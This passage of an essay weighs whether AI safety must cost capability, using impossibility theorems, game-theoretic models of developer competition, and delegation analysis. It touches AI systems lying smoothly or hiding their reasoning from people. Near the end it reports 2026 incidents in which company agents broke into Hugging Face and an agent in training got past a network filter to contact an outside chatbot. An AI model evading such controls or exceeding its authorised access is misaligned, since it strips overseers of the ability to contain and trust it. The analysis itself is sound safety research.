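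Grace extends this to skills that make someone hard to read. People can often tell what others are feeling because most of us can't fully control our faces and voices. We also expect a friend who has been kind for five years to stay kind, partly because faking kindness for that long would be difficult. If a system could lie smoothly or switch to a completely different personality, its past behaviour would give people much less reason to trust it.

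An AI system that monitors its own reasoning closely may be able to report it more accurately, which would make the system easier to understand, but it may also be better at controlling what it reveals. Which of these happens depends on its goals and on how developers train it.

Grace discusses trust between agents and reports no experiments. The argument's practical value depends on how easily a harmful ability can be removed without losing useful ones. A company can stop a clean-up agent from wiping its backups by withholding the backup password, and the agent will still tidy folders just as well. Removing knowledge of hacking would be harder, because the same knowledge helps an agent find security flaws and write safe code. The ability to lie smoothly is harder still to remove, because it draws on the understanding of people that an agent needs to write a tactful email.

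## Is some trade-off unavoidable, by mathematics or by competition?

When a company withholds the backup password from its clean-up agent, the agent has fewer options. One simple argument from optimisation is that a restriction like this can never help an agent do its job, so every safety rule either changes nothing or makes the agent less capable. Some researchers have gone further and tried to prove that no design can be as safe and as capable as people would like. Others think the mathematics hardly matters, because competing companies will drop any safety measure that slows them down.

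### Why a rule can help a limited agent

Suppose f(x) is the true value of an action x. A safety rule permits some of the agent's actions and forbids the rest. Then:

highest f(x) among permitted actions ≤ highest f(x) among all actions

An agent without the rule can still take the best permitted action, so it can always do at least as well. If three plans are worth 5, 8 and 10, a rule against the plan worth 10 loses the agent 2 units, and a rule against the plan worth 5 loses it nothing. Even for a perfect optimiser, then, the argument shows that a rule can't help, but not that it must hurt.

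A real agent doesn't know f, so it picks the action with the highest estimate, and that estimate may be badly wrong. In the earlier example, an agent that trusted its estimates ran an untested script instead of a standard tool. A rule against untested scripts would have raised its average result from 0.3 to 0.8 without improving its judgment.

A rule can also save computation. An agent deciding which of 40 folders to delete has about 1.1 trillion combinations to choose from. If a rule puts 20 of the folders off limits, about a million combinations remain, and an agent that checks a million per second can find the best one in about a second. Without the rule, the same agent would check only about one combination in 18,000 in a minute. It might still find a better combination than the agent with the rule if the 20 protected folders hold most of the junk.

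These gains depend on a rule that removes actions the agent overrates or actions that aren't worth the time to consider. A rule that banned actions at random would usually make the agent worse.

Someone who believes in the trade-off can reply that we should compare designs rather than actions. Among all the programs a machine can run, the most capable one is at least as capable as the most capable safe one. A program that corrected its own estimates, for example, wouldn't need a rule against untested scripts. This is true, but it doesn't determine the size of the gap, which is zero if the most capable program happens to be safe. Developers also don't have the most capable program. They choose among a few candidates using imperfect tests, and most of the models in Plaut's comparison were worse than some other model at both safety and helpfulness.

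### A theorem about accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

To establish a trade-off for every design, someone has to prove that a particular combination of good qualities is impossible. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, do this for three qualities, which they define strictly:

- A system is **accurate** if it never makes a false claim. It may say "don't know". If it answers at random, every answer it has any chance of giving must be right.
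- People **trust** a system if they assume that it is accurate, whether they rely on a proof, on tests or on both.
- A system has **human-level reasoning** if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

People may trust a system that makes mistakes, and they may be unable to confirm that an accurate system is accurate. According to the theorem, no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once.

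The proof adapts arguments that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing published in the 1930s. The task is to decide whether a computer program always finishes or sometimes runs forever. Call the AI system A, and suppose for now that A always gives an answer eventually and always gives the same one. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program, G, that does the following:

1. Ask A whether G always finishes.
2. If A says yes, run forever.
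3. If A says anything else, stop.

If A output "yes", G would run forever and the answer would be false. A is accurate, so it never outputs "yes". G therefore reaches its third line and stops, which means that G always finishes. "No" would also be false, so A can only output "don't know".

People who trust A assume that it is accurate, so they can follow the reasoning above and conclude that G always finishes. This gives them a short proof of a claim that A can never output, so A doesn't have human-level reasoning.

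The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or sometimes never answer. If G ran A and A never answered, G would never finish, so the full version of G doesn't run A. It takes two inputs, a program P and a transcript T of A's supposed computation about P, and checks that every step in T is one that A could have taken. If T is valid and ends with the answer that P always finishes, G runs P on the pair (P, T) and outputs "Not" followed by the result. Otherwise G stops.

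If A is accurate, this version of G always finishes, because it runs P only when A has certified P. If a valid transcript existed in which A certified G, someone could give G its own code and that transcript as inputs. G would then have to output "Not" followed by its own output, which is impossible. So no such transcript can exist, and A has no chance of giving the right answer about G.

The theorem covers any system that can run as a program, including a language model. Developers can't avoid this limit by training a new system, A′, to give the right answer about G, because the same method produces another program on which A′ fails.

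It is less clear that the theorem reveals a weakness in reasoning. A program could ask an employee called Maria whether it will finish, then do the opposite of what she says. Maria can't answer correctly, however clever she is, while a colleague who trusts her can. That doesn't make the colleague a better reasoner. Panigrahy and Sharan claim only that for each accurate and trusted system, there is some problem that people can solve and the system can't, not that people reason better than machines in general.

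### Limited time and approximate answers

No real system has unlimited time, so the time-bounded version of the theorem is closer to practice. In this version, the program uses A to predict whether the program itself will still be running after T steps. If the prediction is that it will, the program stops immediately. Otherwise it runs forever.

Suppose A runs for T′ steps and then outputs the prediction that the program will still be running at step T. The program stops after T′ + c steps, where c is the small number of steps its own instructions take. If T′ + c is less than T, the prediction is false. An accurate system must therefore answer "don't know" unless it runs for more than T − c steps.

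If T is 10¹⁸ and the machine takes a billion steps per second, A has to run for almost 32 years before it can answer. A person who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program won't stop within T steps, and a larger T doesn't make the proof longer.

The same result applies to finding a route through a network. If each state of the program is a place and each step is a one-way road, asking whether the program stops means asking whether a route leads from one place to another. Panigrahy and Sharan show that for some networks with T places, an accurate and trusted system needs almost T steps, even though a short proof shows that no route exists. The difficulty therefore arises even in finite problems with definite answers.

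Another version does not require perfect accuracy. The system answers at random, and its chance of saying "halts" (meaning that the program finishes) must be within 25 percentage points of the program's actual chance of halting. The system may also abstain every time.

The program for this version repeatedly queries the system about the program itself, until it can estimate, with at most a 1% chance of error, whether the system outputs "halts" more than half the time. The program then runs forever if the estimate is yes and stops if it is no. The table shows why only a share of zero works.

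| How often the system says "halts" | How often the program halts | What calibration would require |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | At most 1% | At least 55% |
| 50% | At most 10%, because the estimate rarely settles | Between 25% and 75% |
| 30% | At least 99% | At most 55% |
| Never | At least 99% | Nothing, because the system never gives this answer |

A calibrated system that always finishes its own work can therefore never answer "halts" for a program that halts at least 99% of the time. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that the system must always abstain. Their definition seems slightly looser, since it would also allow the answer "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time, but the system would still never give the right answer.

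This is much stricter than the calibration developers train for, because it must hold for every program, not just on average. A model that handled a million ordinary questions well and this one program badly would still be very well calibrated in the usual sense. The theorem is therefore consistent with the experiments in which training greatly improved calibration but barely changed accuracy.

### How much does an accurate system lose?

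Another version of the theorem, about harm, makes the size of the loss easier to see. Suppose a company has an AI system approve scripts before the clean-up agent runs them. An attacker writes a script that runs the approver on the script itself, then deletes the accounts if the approver classifies it as harmless and does nothing otherwise.

An accurate approver can't say yes, so the script does nothing. A person who trusts the approver can prove that the script is harmless, but the approver can never say so. In the theorem's sense, the approver falls short of human-level reasoning. But the company loses only the use of a script that does nothing, and the approver does what a careful security officer would do.

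Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results cover worst cases and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, more speculatively, that general-purpose systems may in practice encounter problems that refer to the systems themselves. This is plausible for a system that checks code written to call it, or for agents that try to predict one another. The theorem gives no estimate of how often this would happen or how much it would matter.

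Accuracy in this sense is also a poor substitute for safety. A system that made one false claim in a billion would not count as accurate, so the theorem would place no limit on it. Yet that system could be far safer than any human expert. An accurate system could also tell a burglar how to disable an alarm. Panigrahy and Sharan connect accuracy with safety only "in some situations".

The theorem applies to all designs, but it limits only those that must never be wrong. The earlier theorem showed that agents certain to find the best behaviour end up destroyed or incapacitated. Both theorems are good reasons not to demand a perfect guarantee, but they are weak evidence about how much capability designers must give up to make a system somewhat safer.

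*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) reaches a similar view of this family of results. It sorts impossibility theorems by how they work and finds that those based on the limits of deduction, like Gödel's and Turing's, rule out guarantees of 100% security. Other theorems depend on how much an agent would have to compute or communicate, or on how much it can infer from examples.

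### The cost of telling an agent what people want

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a conversation. A group of N agents, including humans, exchange messages about M objectives until their estimates for each objective differ by no more than ε, with a high probability of success. In the worst case, the number of bits they exchange is at least proportional to:

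M × N² × log(1/ε)

This holds even if everyone involved reasons perfectly and has unlimited computing power.

The formula leaves out constant factors, but it shows roughly how the number of bits grows. With one person, one agent, one objective and an allowed difference of 0.001, it gives about 40 bits. With ten people, one agent and 100 objectives, it gives about 121,000 bits, which is about 3,000 times as much but still a tiny file of 15 kilobytes.

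The larger barrier comes from D, the number of different situations the agent may face. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, the later version of Nayebi's paper, shows that under natural assumptions about how the agents communicate, the number of bits they must exchange grows in proportion to M × N² × D. For one objective (M = 1), one person and one agent (N = 2), and 40 folders to keep or delete (D = 2^40), this is about 4.4 trillion bits, or 550 gigabytes. Agents with limited computation, which learn by sampling situations, may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with D.

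Rare situations cause much of the difficulty. If a dangerous combination of folders comes up once in a million jobs, an agent that trains on 1,000 random jobs has a 0.1% chance of seeing it.

These bounds assume that people and agents must agree about every situation and that agreement about one may not help with another. Real preferences have more structure, so a single instruction not to delete the only copy of anything covers billions of combinations of folders. Language models also learn a great deal from ordinary text about what people want. The bounds apply wherever the information comes from, but some sources take very little effort to use.

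Nayebi advises aligning agents with a small set of objectives and concentrating on the situations where safety is at stake. His results are about the effort needed to reach agreement, and they cover all designs within his model. They don't imply that the system will be less capable once people have made that effort, and a developer that makes it once can use the result to serve millions of users.

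### Certifying a system that rewrites itself

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues more broadly that nobody can certify that a general system will stay safe while it rewrites its own code, and therefore that only narrow systems can have a lasting certificate of safety.

He starts from Rice's theorem, which says that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, as long as some programs have that property and others don't. He applies the theorem to systems that change, where a fixed rule turns each program into its successor and makes at least one safe program unsafe. He proves that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the next change will alter its status as safe or unsafe.

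He then draws a stronger conclusion, that no procedure can determine whether a system will be safe after the next change, even if people know it is safe today. This doesn't follow from the proof, and his own example is a counterexample. In it, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the rule changes each program so that it never answers any input except 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so anyone who knows that a program is safe today can correctly predict that it will be unsafe after the change. The original question was undecidable only because nobody can tell in general whether a program is safe today.

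The stronger claim is true for some other rules. Suppose a program counts as safe if it answers 0 to its first question, and the rule moves its second answer into first place. Knowing that the program is safe today then doesn't help predict whether it will stay safe, because that depends on its second answer, which no general procedure can predict. But whether the claim holds depends on which changes a system can make to itself, which developers partly control.

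Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting self-modification to a small, fixed set of changes can avoid the problem, but this gives up some self-improvement. He also says his results don't imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

A developer can also use a checker that approves a change only when it can prove the change safe. Suppose a system proposes 100 improvements, of which 90 are safe, and the checker can prove this for 60 of them. The developer installs those 60 and avoids every harmful change, but loses the other 30 safe ones, giving up some capability for certainty. By Rice's theorem, any such checker must reject some safe programs, but the theorem doesn't determine whether these are 30% of the useful ones or a few that nobody would write.

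His argument against using one AI system to supervise another has the same limitation. A supervisor powerful enough to understand a general system is also a general system, so someone has to certify the supervisor too, and so on without end. That rules out a final certificate, but a supervisor that catches 99% of harmful changes could still be very useful.

### Breadth against error

Language generation involves a trade-off that doesn't depend on self-reference. A generator sees a growing list of valid examples and tries to produce new ones without being told the rule behind them. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proved that if the generator has a list of possible rules, even an infinite one, it can always reach a point after which everything it produces is valid. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proved that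 for most such lists, the generator can't also have breadth, which means being able to produce every valid example it hasn't yet seen. The proof covers a large class of generators, including models that predict the next token.

An example with integers shows why. Suppose the valid numbers are either all the integers or all those from some lower limit upwards, where the limit is zero or below. A generator that produces only positive numbers is never wrong, but it will never produce −3, even if −3 is valid. To have breadth, it must work out how far down the valid numbers go. If the lowest example so far is −7, the limit may be −7, or there may be no limit. A generator that assumes no limit may produce −8 by mistake, and one that assumes a limit of −7 may miss valid numbers. New examples can keep lowering the minimum, so no method is sure to end up with both breadth and freedom from error.

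The impossibility depends on the generator receiving only valid examples. Being told that −8 is invalid would reveal that there is a limit and leave only a few possibilities. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a generator given both valid and invalid examples can achieve both aims for any such list of rules. They suggest that feedback after pretraining can serve the same purpose as invalid examples for language models.

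A clean-up agent that learns only from folders that employees have deleted faces a similar trade-off. It can stay safe by deleting only the most obvious junk, or it can delete everything that might be junk and sometimes be wrong. If it also has records of deletions that employees refused or had to reverse, it can become both more useful and safer. Better information remedies this trade-off, as it did needless refusals.

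### If rivals skip the safety work

None of these theorems shows that making today's AI systems safer requires giving up much capability. Competition could still create a trade-off, because a company that adopts a safety measure with even a small drawback may fall behind one that doesn't.

Suppose two developers share a market worth 100 units. Safety work costs each of them 2 units. A developer that skips the work releases its products sooner and takes 10 units of business from a rival that does it. Skipping also raises the risk of an accident that would damage the whole industry. For each developer that skips, this added risk costs each of the two an average of 6 units. The table shows what the first developer earns.

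| | Rival does the safety work | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| First developer does the work | 48 | 32 |
| First developer skips it | 54 | 38 |

The first developer earns 6 more by skipping the work, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both skip it and earn 38 each, although they would earn 48 each if both did it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Whether developers skip safety work depends on how much business they gain by skipping it. Suppose a developer gains 3 units instead of 10. If its rival does the work, the developer earns 48 by doing it too and 47 by skipping it. If its rival skips the work, the developer earns 39 by doing it and 38 by skipping it. Both developers therefore do the work without any agreement. With these figures, this happens whenever the gain is below 4 units. A safety technique that also makes the product better, and so has a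 negative alignment tax, can bring the gain below that level or turn it into a loss.

### Would customers punish an unsafe agent?

The main reason to expect little gain from skipping safety work is that customers don't want unreliable agents. A car rental firm that loses its database to an agent in nine seconds will probably look for a different agent, and other firms that read about it may do the same.

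But a customer only needs an agent to be good enough to be worth using, not perfectly safe. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) analyses when it is rational to hand decisions to an agent whose values differ from one's own, as people often do with financial advisers who charge fees. The analysis considers three things: how closely the agent's values match the customer's, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach, meaning the options it has.

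They first prove that a customer should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent only if the two are almost perfectly aligned. This means that she would agree with the agent's preferences in every case if she learned exactly what it believed and valued. A single strong disagreement rules out unlimited delegation, because some decision will depend on it.

Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, Alice can open any of three boxes or leave them shut, and each contains a random gain or loss. If she decides sensibly, the boxes are worth 2, 0 and 0 to her on average, or 0.67 per box. Bob has the same beliefs and values, but he can also open two boxes worth 2.5 and 5, which raises his average to 1.9 per box. Alice should let Bob choose even if he keeps up to 1.23 per box for himself. By the same reasoning, a company might accept a clean-up agent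 that steers it towards the vendor's own overpriced storage, if the agent does enough good work to make up for it.

The method Herrmann and colleagues use to score such choices can favor a losing one. In another example, a box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability, and an adviser who can rule out one of the wrong values charges Alice $50 to decide for her whether to open it. Their method favors hiring him. But his decisions are worth at most about $23 per box on average, so Alice would do better to leave the box shut and not hire him.

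The distinction between general and limited delegation still seems right, and it gives customers a reason to restrict an agent's permissions. A company may sensibly let an imperfect agent organize its files but not manage its bank accounts.

The analysis also shows why customers' self-interest is not enough for safety, since it counts only what happens to the person who delegates. Suppose agent A produces 10 units of value per job and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss of 2,000. Agent B is slower and produces 9 units, but its chance of causing the same loss is 1 in 10,000.

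| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Net value if the customer bears the whole loss | 8 | 8.8 |
| Net value to a customer who bears a quarter of it | 9.5 | 8.95 |
| Net value to everyone | 8 | 8.8 |

A customer will choose the safer agent if they bear the whole loss, but the more dangerous one if three quarters of the loss falls on suppliers and other outsiders. Making the customer or the developer pay for harm to outsiders would correct this.

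Customers must also be able to see the difference in safety. A trial of 100 jobs will probably reveal no disaster from either agent, so a company will conclude that A is better because it does more. Competition therefore rewards the kinds of safety that customers can observe and benefit from, such as not losing their own files. It does much less to prevent rare disasters or harm to people who have no say in the purchase.

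### What the AI companies did in 2026

A policy change at Anthropic in 2026 gives some evidence about whether companies will slow development for the sake of safety when their rivals might not. In February, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will have in place as its models become more capable. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that version 3.0 dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

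The company's policy change follows the logic of a prisoner's dilemma. The change can be defended on safety grounds, since a careful developer that stops alone may let less careful ones take over. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

Developers did pause some training later in the year. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

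In September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped the affected run and paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever tools were involved. Later that month, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

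These decisions count against the strongest version of the competition argument, in which a company drops every safety measure that puts it at a disadvantage. Both companies accepted delays without waiting for an agreement. But the pauses came after incidents that had already embarrassed the companies or harmed others, when continuing would also have had drawbacks. The summer pauses also lasted only weeks. They are weak evidence that a company would stop for a year, or stop because of a danger that had not yet caused visible harm.

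The heads of the companies have asked for help with the problem. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. According to ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to ETV Bharat, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

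Developers can change the dilemma by each promising to do the safety work only if the other does, because neither then gains by skipping it. In the first table, each earns 48 if both do the work and 38 if neither does, so both prefer to do it. This works only if each can tell whether the other has kept its promise, since a developer that skips the work in secret still earns 54. Evaluators inside the companies could check this if they had enough access and were free to report what they found. In late September, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.
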